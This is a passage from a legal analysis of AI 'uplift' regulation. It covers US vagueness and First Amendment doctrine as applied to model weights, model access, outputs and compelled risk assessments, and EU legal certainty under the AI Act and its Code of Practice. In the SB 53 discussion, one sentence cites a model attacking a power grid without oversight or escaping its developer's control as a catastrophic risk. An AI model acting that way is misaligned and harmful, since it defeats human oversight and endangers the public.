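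The Court set the orders aside because the broadcasters had no fair warning. Justice Anthony Kennedy restated the vagueness doctrine's two requirements, fair notice and limits on arbitrary enforcement. He added that when a law touches speech, courts must insist on "rigorous adherence to those requirements", because people who can't tell what the law forbids may not say things they are entitled to say. But Kennedy also thought such an abrupt change would have been unfair on any subject, so the stricter test probably didn't decide the case. The Court did not strike down the word "indecent".

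Kennedy also wrote that a rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove, not merely because an incriminating fact may be hard to prove. By that test, the example statute is vague because it doesn't specify the comparison. An inconclusive trial would not make it vague. A regulator could also repeat the Commission's mistake by announcing one comparison and then penalising a developer under another.

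A law can pass the stricter test. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the plaintiffs wanted to teach and advise, which is plainly speech, and the Court still found the term "expert advice or assistance" clear enough.

### The source-code decisions

The argument that releasing a model is speech comes from a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused it for both. Bernstein sued and won in the district court. On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

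The panel ruled only on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It did not decide whether the First Amendment covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion for rehearing by a larger group of judges, but the dispute ended before they ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although other courts have often cited it.

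The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about encryption code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment applied to the source code of a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. But it upheld an order against distributing the code, because the order targeted what the program did and affected expression only incidentally. *Corley* is the most useful of these cases for a state defending an uplift law, because the court accepted that code is speech and still let the government regulate what the code does.

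### Publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for a federal inquiry into open models, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that such rules should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of review, which requires the government to prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

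Rozenshtein thinks the source-code cases weigh against treating model weights as speech. He argues that programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading a list of weights, whose main purpose is to instruct a computer. He cites law professor Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger* that a padlock isn't speech, even if the best way to explain a new one may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article about California's SB 1047, adds that a machine-learning process produces the weights, so no human writes them.

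Researchers share model weights to study them, and they can learn things from a published model that they couldn't learn from a paper. But a biologist can also learn a great deal from a virus sample, and few people think the First Amendment protects mailing one to a colleague. Rozenshtein seems to be right on this point.

Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A developer might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, although the government could still restrict them for an important reason unrelated to the protest. The more significant exception concerns users. The government could not ban a video game on the ground that nobody reads its object code, and a ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein replies that most people use models that run on a company's servers and don't need the weights. That is a good answer when a law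 restricts only open-weight models, but it does not help a state defend the example statute, which would keep a model from the public in any form.

The speech claim for weights is thus fairly weak, except where it relies on what people do with the model. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled but still recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections. Even if a court accepted the claim, it would probably follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could burden speech no more than that interest requires. A law with only this incidental effect on speech is less certain to need the extra clarity that Kennedy described.

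### Offering access to a model

A person who queries a model on a company's servers receives an answer but not the model's weights. This distinction became important on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, casts doubt on whether such access is an "export" under the department's rules, because the user receives none of the underlying technology. The source-code cases are also less useful to a company that sells access, since it hands over no code. Its speech claim has to rely on the model's answers or on its customers' rights.

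On 23 June, the company Legion LegalTech sued over the order. It argued in part that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress exempted from some sanctions to protect the free flow of information. This argument relies on a statute, though it resembles the First Amendment claim. The end of the controls, which Anthropic announced on 30 June in a statement quoted by Tsai (2026), probably left the court with little to decide.

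Customers have a better constitutional argument than the company. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social networking sites. The lawyer Preston Byrne, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that a chatbot's user is both speaker and listener, because the user's prompts produce the whole conversation. On that view, government controls on how people use chatbots regulate the users' own expression.

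These arguments would be strong against a law that barred someone from using any chatbot. The example statute would withhold one model and leave others available, so it would burden people's expression much less. The burden would grow if every capable model gave meaningful uplift, because the law would then remove the best tools for writing and research along with the help for attackers. thezvi doubts that courts will accept Byrne's argument and predicts that, if they did, the government would stop companies from training such models.

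### The model's answers

A federal court in Florida has ruled on whether a model's answers are speech, but only at an early stage of a case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused because it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

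In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) calls the ruling plainly wrong. He compares a company's choice of training data and guardrails to a newspaper editor's choices, which the First Amendment protects. He also argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it.

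The comparison between developers and editors is weak for weapons information. Few developers would call instructions for making a pathogen their message, and many train their models to withhold them. An uplift law would mostly reinforce that editorial choice. The listener's right is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company meant to say what the model wrote.

The scholars writing in Lawfare consider a general-purpose model a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself. They don't think ChatGPT's choice of the best Beatle expresses OpenAI's view, because no one at the company has to agree with it. They accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding models to criticise the government, but they expect limits on hazardous capabilities to survive intermediate scrutiny. They also note that courts already allow the government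 to restrict speech that is integral to a crime.

That exception applies much more clearly to an answer that guides a terrorist through making a weapon than to an answer given to a vaccine researcher, though the two answers may be identical. A ban on releasing any model that could give such answers would deny the researcher useful information in order to keep it from the terrorist, and a vague ban would encourage developers to withhold more information than the law requires.

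The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold discusses. A Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted under an ordinance over an obscene book in his shop. The First Amendment did not protect the book, but the Court struck down the ordinance because it made him liable even if he did not know what the book contained. A bookseller facing that liability would stock only what he had inspected, and his customers would lose access to lawful books as well. The example statute has no scienter requirement either, and no developer can inspect every answer its model might give. If those answers are speech, *Smith* would be a serious objection to the statute even if the legislature defined "meaningful" precisely.

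A court that treated answers as speech would also have to choose a level of scrutiny. Laws that single out speech because of its topic get strict scrutiny, as the Ninth Circuit restated in its 2026 *NetChoice* decision, and a law about help with biological weapons appears to do that. Preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as a state could have, so the parties would dispute whether the law was narrowly tailored. Vagueness would hurt the state on this question too, because the state could hardly show that the law restricts no more speech than necessary if the law's reach is unclear.

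The claim that a model's answers are protected speech is therefore substantial for a chatbot. It is much weaker for a specialised model that designs proteins, a purpose that Lawfare's scholars give as an example of one with no expression in it. A biological weapons law might well count as regulating speech when applied to the chatbot, but as regulating a product when applied to the protein model.

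### A developer's written risk assessment

A developer's report on the dangers of its model is speech in the ordinary sense, because people wrote it to tell others what they think. The legal question is whether a state can require developers to write one, since the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak.

In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a duty of this kind at an earlier stage of the dispute over California's design code for children's online services. The code required a business to write a report before offering any new online service that children were likely to use. The business had to consider eight factors, including whether the service could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. It also had to record any risk of "material detriment" to children and make a timed plan to reduce that risk before children gained access.

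California argued that the reports encouraged good data management and that the state would keep them confidential. The panel held that the requirement compelled speech by making businesses "opine on potential harm to children", and that confidentiality did not change this, because the First Amendment can apply even if only the government reads the words. It also held that the state was using businesses as censors by requiring them to find potentially harmful material and plan how to keep children away from it. The panel found a facial challenge suitable because every covered business had to ask the same question, even if it concluded that its service was harmless. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail, according to Tech Policy Press' *Federal Appeals Court Narrows Injunction of California Age-Appropriate Design Code*. The injunction against the requirement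 was still in force in March 2026.

SB 53 looks similar in some ways. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes, to report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. A test can measure how a model performs, but whether the result amounts to a "material" risk is a matter of opinion. NetChoice (2026), the trade association that won the 2024 ruling, has already made this kind of argument about AI, telling Tennessee legislators in April that a bill requiring developers to produce safety plans, audits and risk disclosures raised serious First Amendment concerns.

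But the two laws require opinions on different subjects, and that difference probably matters more than the resemblance. In a passage quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the 2024 panel objected that businesses had to measure "the risk that children will be exposed to disfavored speech online". It acknowledged that a duty to report other kinds of risk might not be a problem. SB 53 concerns mass casualties and enormous property damage. A model that attacks a power grid without human oversight, or escapes its developer's control, does harm without exposing anyone to an idea.

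The weapons part of SB 53 is closer to the design code, because a chatbot gives "expert-level assistance" by answering questions. A challenger could argue that California makes developers estimate the risk that their models will say something dangerous. But the design code made businesses report children's exposure to harmful content as a risk in itself, while SB 53 covers a model's answers only if there is a material risk that they will contribute to a physical or financial disaster. If courts read the 2024 ruling to forbid every compelled opinion about risk, they would also endanger much of privacy law. According to the National Law Review, 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws require assessments of high-risk data processing.

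The level of scrutiny is less predictable. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising, the state can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. A developer's test scores would fit that description, but its view of how likely a catastrophe is may not. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, the trial judge thought training-data summaries were probably commercial speech, though according to an analysis in Lawfare, he examined the law more closely than courts have traditionally examined disclosure rules. xAI wants to confine *Zauderer* to advertising that might deceive consumers or speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that if appeals courts agreed, the disclosure duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be in doubt.

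Developers have their clearest claim that a law regulates speech when it compels them to produce a risk assessment, but SB 53 has a good chance of surviving that challenge.

### Uplift laws under the stricter test

Kennedy wanted laws that regulate speech to be especially clear so that people would not censor themselves. A vague duty to disclose has nearly the opposite effect, because a cautious developer discloses more. The extra disclosure intrudes on the developer's right to stay silent, but it does not deprive anyone of information. A disclosure law should therefore need less precision than a ban on release, even if both regulate speech.

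SB 53's incident-reporting requirements would probably meet the stricter test. Its planning duties are more open to challenge because they depend on prediction, but they would probably pass too, since the act has a good-faith exemption and relies on developers' own thresholds. A court could disagree if it strictly applied the Ninth Circuit's recent reasoning about "materially detrimental."

The example statute would probably be too vague to regulate speech. Under the lenient test, a court might let later cases settle which comparison to use, but if releasing a model is speech, developers would be withholding protected speech while they waited. A legislature could fix this by settling the five points that "meaningful uplift" leaves open and punishing only developers who knew that their model reached the specified level. A ban written that way would probably be clear enough for a speech rule,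 but the state would still have to separately justify restricting the speech.

The FRONTIER Act has a different difficulty. Its suspension orders would be clear about what a developer could not do, but if releasing a model is speech, an order that blocks a release is a prior restraint, a government prohibition on speech before it occurs. Courts presume prior restraints are invalid, and Bernstein won in the district court on that ground. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a study of proposals to license models and classify research, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection, so the bill's drafters can't ignore the possibility. The bill's procedural limits on these orders would help the government defend them, but its loose definition of an "imminent" risk would not.

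The bill's outside assessments are probably its most vulnerable part. Much of a chatbot's benefit comes from what it tells people, so an assessor weighing its benefits against catastrophic risk would be federally required to judge how valuable its answers are. That requirement resembles the reports the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024 more than anything in SB 53 does.

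## How EU law's legal-certainty principle treats such terms

A developer that offers its model in the European Union has to challenge a vague EU law under the principle of legal certainty, because the First Amendment and the void-for-vagueness doctrine do not apply to EU law. European courts state this principle in stricter language than American courts use for vagueness, but in practice they have tolerated very loose terms, and they expect a lot of the companies that have to follow those terms.

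### Clear rules and lawful penalties

In its *Intertanko* judgment on pollution from ships, the Court of Justice (2008), the EU's highest court, held that rules must let people "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". The rest of the judgment shows that the Court does not take this requirement literally. A literal reading would rule out any law containing the word "reasonable".

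A law that punishes people must also define the offence and its penalty before the act takes place. This principle is in Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. The Court of Justice regards it as a specific form of legal certainty. A law satisfies the principle if people can tell from its wording, and if necessary from how courts have interpreted it, what will make them liable.

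An AI developer fined under the EU's AI Act could probably invoke Article 49, even though the Act's fines are administrative rather than criminal. The Court has applied Article 49 to companies fined for breaking competition law, and the EU legislature classes those fines as non-criminal too.

American and European judges both expect businesses to take legal advice and accept that earlier rulings can make a vague statute clear. European judges rely more on both ideas. They have expected professionals to take advice even when the penalty was criminal, and they have upheld fines based on an interpretation of the law that no court had yet given.

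Unlike the American doctrine, EU law has no separate test for arbitrary enforcement. European courts control officials' discretion mainly by reviewing how they used it. The European Commission must give reasons for its decisions and treat comparable companies alike, and the courts can cancel or reduce a fine based on their own assessment of the facts.

A company can rarely sue to annul an EU regulation directly. It usually has to wait for a decision addressed to it and then argue that the regulation behind the decision is invalid. The General Court of the European Union explained in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) that if this argument succeeds, the regulation becomes inapplicable and the decision is invalid as a result. The company contests the law as written, as in an American facial challenge, but only after someone has applied it.

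A developer that withholds a model out of caution would have no decision to challenge in court. The shipping organisations in *Intertanko* avoided a similar problem by suing the British government, and the British court referred their questions to the EU Court of Justice. Developers of general-purpose models would find that route harder, because the Commission itself enforces the rules on those models and there may be no national measure to challenge.

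### Loose terms that survived

In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold vitamin C, antiseptics and similar goods. French law let only pharmacists sell "medicinal products", and French courts disagreed about whether some of these goods, particularly vitamin C, fell within the definition. The manager argued that he could not have known his sales were illegal. The Strasbourg court found no violation of Article 7. It accepted that a definition may have grey areas at its edges if it is clear in the large majority of cases, and it expected professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. With good legal advice, the manager would have known that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

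This standard is demanding because, under *Cantoni*, a professional who goes ahead in a grey area does so at his own risk, even if his lawyer warned only of a real risk of prosecution and did not say that the conduct was unlawful. Disagreement among lower courts counted against the law in *Johnson* but served more as a warning to the manager in *Cantoni*. Lawyers would surely warn a developer of a real risk of prosecution if its model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 15%.

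*Intertanko* concerned a 2005 directive that required member states to punish polluting discharges from ships if they were intentional, reckless or caused by "serious negligence". The directive defined none of these terms. Steamship Mutual, a marine insurer, described the industry's fear that authorities would assume serious fault if a spill had serious consequences.

The Court upheld the term "serious negligence". It reasoned that a test for liability has to cover situations nobody can list in advance, that every member state's legal system already used the concept of negligence, and that each state would define the offence when putting the directive into national law. It also defined serious negligence as a "patent breach" of a duty of care that the person should have and could have met, given their knowledge, abilities and situation. That definition depends on the conduct and not on the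 size of the spill, so it partly answered the industry's fear.

Gary Marcus's reading of OpenAI's 2024 study suggests that the same confusion could arise over uplift. A court interpreting "meaningful uplift" would have to decide whether the phrase refers to how much the model helps or how bad the result could be.

In *Evonik Degussa* (C-266/06 P, 2008), the vague terms concerned the size of the penalty. The Commission could fine companies for cartels up to 10% of their turnover, taking into account the "gravity" and "duration" of the infringement. It had fined Degussa about €118 million over a cartel in methionine, an ingredient of animal feed, and a lower court had cut this to about €91 million. Degussa argued that these criteria gave the Commission almost unlimited discretion. The Court of Justice disagreed, pointing to the ceiling, the Commission's published practice and the judges' power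 to review fines. It held that a well-informed company, with advice if necessary, could foresee how the Commission would calculate a fine and roughly how large it would be, and did not need to be able to predict the exact amount.

*AC-Treuhand* (C-194/14 P, 2015) is harder on companies. AC-Treuhand was a Swiss consultancy that organised meetings and supplied sales data for two cartels of companies making additives for plastics. EU law prohibits "agreements between undertakings" and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The consultancy made no additives, so it argued that it could not have foreseen that these words covered it. The advocate general, who advises the Court, recommended annulling the €348,000 in fines, but the Court upheld them. It acknowledged that when the cartels were operating, the EU courts had not yet ruled on a consultancy's role, but held that the firm should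 have expected the broad wording to cover it, if necessary after taking advice.

The Court took a similar approach to criminal penalties in *Rosneft* (C-72/15, 2017). Rosneft, a Russian oil company, argued that EU sanctions against Russia were too unclear to support Britain's criminal penalties for breaching them. The Court had to interpret one disputed term, "financial assistance", in the same judgment, and decided that it did not cover a bank's processing of a payment as such. It nevertheless held that a member state could impose criminal penalties for breaching the sanctions before any ruling had clarified what the sanctions meant.

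Under these judgments, a new interpretation must still have been reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. The Strasbourg court enforced a similar limit in *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009). Estonia had convicted the head of its privatisation agency of misusing his office and causing "significant damage". The Estonian courts found significant damage partly because he had put state assets at risk, although the loss had not happened. The Strasbourg court ruled that the law, interpreted through such broad notions and vague criteria, was not clear enough for a criminal conviction. *Liivik* is probably the most useful of these cases for an AI developer, since it too involved the word "significant" and a harm that had not occurred.

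### A number without a counting method

Companies have also invoked legal certainty to challenge a numerical threshold. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes extra duties on platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. In April 2023 the Commission decided that the German fashion shop Zalando was one of them.

Zalando objected that the act gave no clear method for counting users, so some platforms had reported all their visitors and others only customers who logged in. Zalando had published a figure of 83.341 million users. But the relevant duties apply to platforms that carry other sellers' goods, and Zalando also sells its own. Other sellers accounted for 37% of sales by value, so Zalando multiplied its users by 37% to get 30.836 million, which was below the threshold.

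The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected the challenge on 3 September 2025. According to a digest from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Zalando's site showed its own goods alongside other sellers' goods, and the company could not tell which users had seen the other sellers' goods. The Commission could therefore presume that all 83 million had seen them.

On legal certainty, Zalando pointed out that the German text counted only users with their "Sitz", or domicile, in the EU, and did not define the word. The judges replied that other language versions showed that only a user's location mattered, and that Zalando itself had counted users that way. Zalando also argued that companies could undercount by leaving out people who refused cookies. The judges read the act's preamble as allowing a platform to overcount sometimes but never to undercount, and left each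 company to choose a reliable method.

The act let the Commission adopt a counting method, but it had not done so. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by an Irish law firm, notes that the court did not think this made the rule uncertain, because legal certainty doesn't require a law to remove all doubt. According to the firm, the court saw differences between companies' methods as a sign that some were complying badly, not as a defect in the act.

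That reasoning would help a regulator defend an uplift term. Like the term in that case, "meaningful uplift" mainly lacks a method of measurement, and a court that followed *Zalando* might tell developers to choose a reliable comparison and take responsibility for it. However, Zalando could safely count generously and accept some extra duties, while a developer that measures generously under the example statute may have to withhold a lawful model. People can also agree more easily on what makes a visitor count reliable than on whether to compare a model with the internet or with competing models.

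Amazon challenged the same threshold, but argued that the duties violated its Charter rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, and did not rely on legal certainty. It thought the legislature could have used "qualitative" criteria instead of a user count. The Commission had considered and rejected such criteria when drafting the law, partly because judging platforms case by case could create legal uncertainty. The General Court of the European Union ruled against Amazon on 19 November 2025. It relied on the delay and cost of case-by-case decisions and did not decide whether qualitative criteria would be too uncertain.

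A trade association supporting Amazon also complained that some of the act's duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", were vague. The court answered only that the association had not shown that any lack of precision stopped the duties from protecting consumers. The complaint was part of an argument about proportionality, so the ruling doesn't establish that a duty to manage systemic risk is clear enough to support a fine.

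Both companies appealed. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*), and legal certainty is among its six grounds (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). Amazon appealed too (Tar, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, 2026). The Commission also appealed the Amazon ruling, even though it had won, because it thinks the judges should not have let Amazon use a challenge to its designation to attack certain provisions of the act (MLex, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission*, 2026). If the Commission succeeds, an AI developer that contests its own designation might find it harder to attack the duties that follow.

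The General Court ruled on 14 October 2026 on another challenge to the threshold, brought by Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat. Legal certainty was again among the issues, according to the headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). The threshold now also directly affects an AI company. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

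### The wording of the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and Article 3(64) defines those capabilities as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

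Article 51 allows a model to enter this class in two ways:

- It has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".
- The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex such as its number of parameters, its training data, the types of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and its number of users.

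The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules "intentionally or negligently". The maximum is "3 % of their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million.

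The act's closest wording to "uplift" is in Recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble. The recital includes "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development" among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A recital can guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot impose a duty by itself.

Some of the uncertainty is about which risks count. In a commentary for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues call the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" vague, because older and simpler systems also cause many of the harms people worry about, such as discrimination. The objection is weaker for weapons, since older systems could not guide a beginner through laboratory work. The word "systemic" might also be unclear, but the *Amazon* ruling helps somewhat. Amazon had argued that online shops, unlike banks, do not form a system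 and so cannot create systemic risk. The court replied that under the Digital Services Act the term means a risk to society as a whole. The AI Act's definition seems to use it in much the same sense.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is more awkward, because its threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. A model that matches the most advanced ones today may not do so a year from now, even though it still gives its users as much help with a weapon. Its developer also has to follow competitors' results to know whether the model meets the definition.

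The definition may supply part of the comparison that "meaningful uplift" leaves out, though, because it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models as a group. If the existing open-weight model in the invented trial belongs to that group, then a risk that both models create is still specific to the group's capabilities. The relevant baseline would be closer to the internet's 10%, and the developer could not easily escape the definition by showing that its own model adds only one percentage point. But if the existing model is old and weak, its 14% suggests that most of the risk does not come from high-impact capabilities.

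It is also unclear whether the act's rules on systemic risk cover specialised biological models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. But under the act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and such a model must display "significant generality", which the act does not define. ESM3 performs many different tasks, but they all involve proteins.

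The Commission's 2025 guidelines seem to exclude ESM3, because their criterion is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, and that each model needs a case-by-case assessment. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, although they find the annex's explicit mention of biological sequences hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If the Commission reversed its position and fined the developer of such a model for past conduct, the guidelines would be good evidence that the developer could not have foreseen the fine.

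### The Code of Practice and developers' own criteria

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to describing uplift. Developers sign it voluntarily. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine, including the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. That risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", in the design, development, acquisition, release or use of such weapons.

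The first phrase closely resembles wording in President Biden's revoked executive order, except that the order referred to non-experts. "Malicious actors" can include experts, and the second phrase would cover a model that helps a trained biologist make a more harmful weapon. The Code therefore covers experts as well as novices, which settles one of the five points that "meaningful uplift" leaves open. It also lists human uplift studies among the ways to evaluate a model, but it does not quantify "significantly" or set a baseline.

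Instead, the Code has signatories write their own acceptance criteria. For each of the four listed risks, a developer must set "measurable" risk tiers, defined by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must then explain why the tiers are appropriate, how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safety margin it will allow. The developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

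In the invented trial, one signatory could set its threshold at twice the internet group's success rate, which the new model does not reach, and another at a gain of 5 percentage points, which the model does reach. Both thresholds are measurable, so each developer would know what its own framework required. That is an improvement on the example statute, and on California's SB 53, which doesn't require companies' thresholds to be measurable. But neither developer could be sure that the Commission's AI Office would accept its threshold.

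*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports a criticism by a scholar named Carey, who argues that the act's reliance on systemic risk builds uncertainty into the law and leaves private companies to define critical risks. The point about companies is fair, but letting them define the risks also reduces their uncertainty.

### The case law applied to these words

The Commission could cite a good deal of case law if a developer challenged "systemic risk" as too uncertain. Legislators cannot list in advance every way a general-purpose model might help an attacker, just as they could not list every way a ship's crew might be careless. The act addresses a small number of sophisticated companies, which are expected under *Cantoni* and *AC-Treuhand* to take advice and proceed carefully. The recital and the Code both mention lower barriers to making weapons, so no developer could claim surprise that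 the Commission considers this a systemic risk. *Rosneft* also suggests that the Commission need not wait for a court to interpret the definition before enforcing it.

The developer would reply that in most of these cases the law was already better established. "Serious negligence" was already used in every EU legal system, and competition law had decades of decisions by the time of *AC-Treuhand*. "Systemic risk" from an AI model has no settled meaning in national law, and even the scientists who run uplift trials don't agree on what "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" means. Member states had to supply a definition in *Intertanko*, but they will not do so here because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly. Legal advice would help only a little, since a lawyer could say only that the question is open. *Liivik* shows that a court can find a penalty unlawful when it depends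 on broad notions of risk and significance.

The act itself would probably survive. The Court of Justice would more likely interpret "systemic risk", as it did "serious negligence", than strike down the act, and it could use the act's purposes to choose a baseline and a type of user. The example statute would probably survive in the same way if it were an EU regulation. The Court of Justice seems more willing than American courts to supply a definition itself rather than strike down a vague law and leave the legislature to rewrite it.

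A developer could challenge a particular fine more easily than the act itself. Suppose the Commission fined the developer whose users succeeded 15% of the time for concluding that its model's risk was acceptable. If the developer had documented a reasonable choice of comparison, it could argue that it could not have foreseen the Commission choosing a different one, and that it had not been negligent. A developer whose users succeeded 60% of the time would have no such argument.

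The Commission can avoid much of the difficulty by fining developers for clearer breaches. A company that never evaluates its model, or refuses to supply information, breaks the act however the Court defines uplift. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that ignores such an instruction knows what it has failed to do, as it would under the suspension orders in the federal FRONTIER Act. The vague words would then matter mainly in deciding whether the instruction was justified, which the developer could challenge in court.

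### Whether a fine could rest on the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In *Könecke* (1984), a case about farm subsidies, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The AI Act does not list a breach of the Code as a ground for a fine. To fine a signatory for releasing a model above the risk tier it had set for itself, the Commission would have to prove that the signatory had also broken the act, presumably the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

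A fine could not rest on the Code alone, but breaking a commitment under it could make a fine more likely and easier to defend. Under the act, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't must show that they comply by other adequate means. A signatory that ignored its own tier could no longer rely on the Code on that point. It would also give the Commission strong evidence of negligence, because its own documents would show that it considered the risk unacceptable. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the size of a fine.

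A developer that kept its promises could use the Code in its defence. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines on fines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Commission did not write the Code, but found it adequate in August 2025. If the Commission accepted a developer's tiers and later fined the developer for following them, the developer would have a strong claim that the fine was unforeseeable.

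The Commission might prefer to fix a single meaning of "significantly" for everyone, but two rulings of 10 September 2025 suggest that it would have to be careful about which type of legal act it used. The Commission had devised a common method for counting users, to share out the cost of supervising large platforms, and attached it to its individual fee decisions for Meta and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's digest reports that the General Court did not object to a common method. It annulled the decisions because the Digital Services Act required the Commission to adopt the method in a delegated act, which is general legislation that the Parliament and the member states can block. It kept the fees in place for up to 12 months after the rulings became final so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

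The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold and the designation criteria by delegated act, and give a code of practice general validity across the EU by implementing act. If the Commission instead first set a uniform uplift threshold in a decision against one developer, it would invite the objection that it had legislated through the wrong procedure.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

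The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about two weeks after the Commission issued its guidelines. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission proposed amendments to the act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, after the pressure to simplify EU technology law that Lenhart and colleagues describe. The amendments mostly concern a different part of the act, on "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for those uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's proposal did not change the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact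 capabilities or the fines for general-purpose models, so it did not clarify the uplift question.

Developers may wait a long time for a court to do so. Zalando waited 29 months after its designation in April 2023 for the General Court's ruling, even though that dispute concerned a number. The Commission can change its guidelines much faster than the legislature can amend the act, which Lenhart and colleagues see as trading some certainty for flexibility. They also point out that the guidelines never explain what it means for a model to perform tasks "competently", another word without a measure in the act's definition of a general-purpose model.

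## The case for replacing words with numbers

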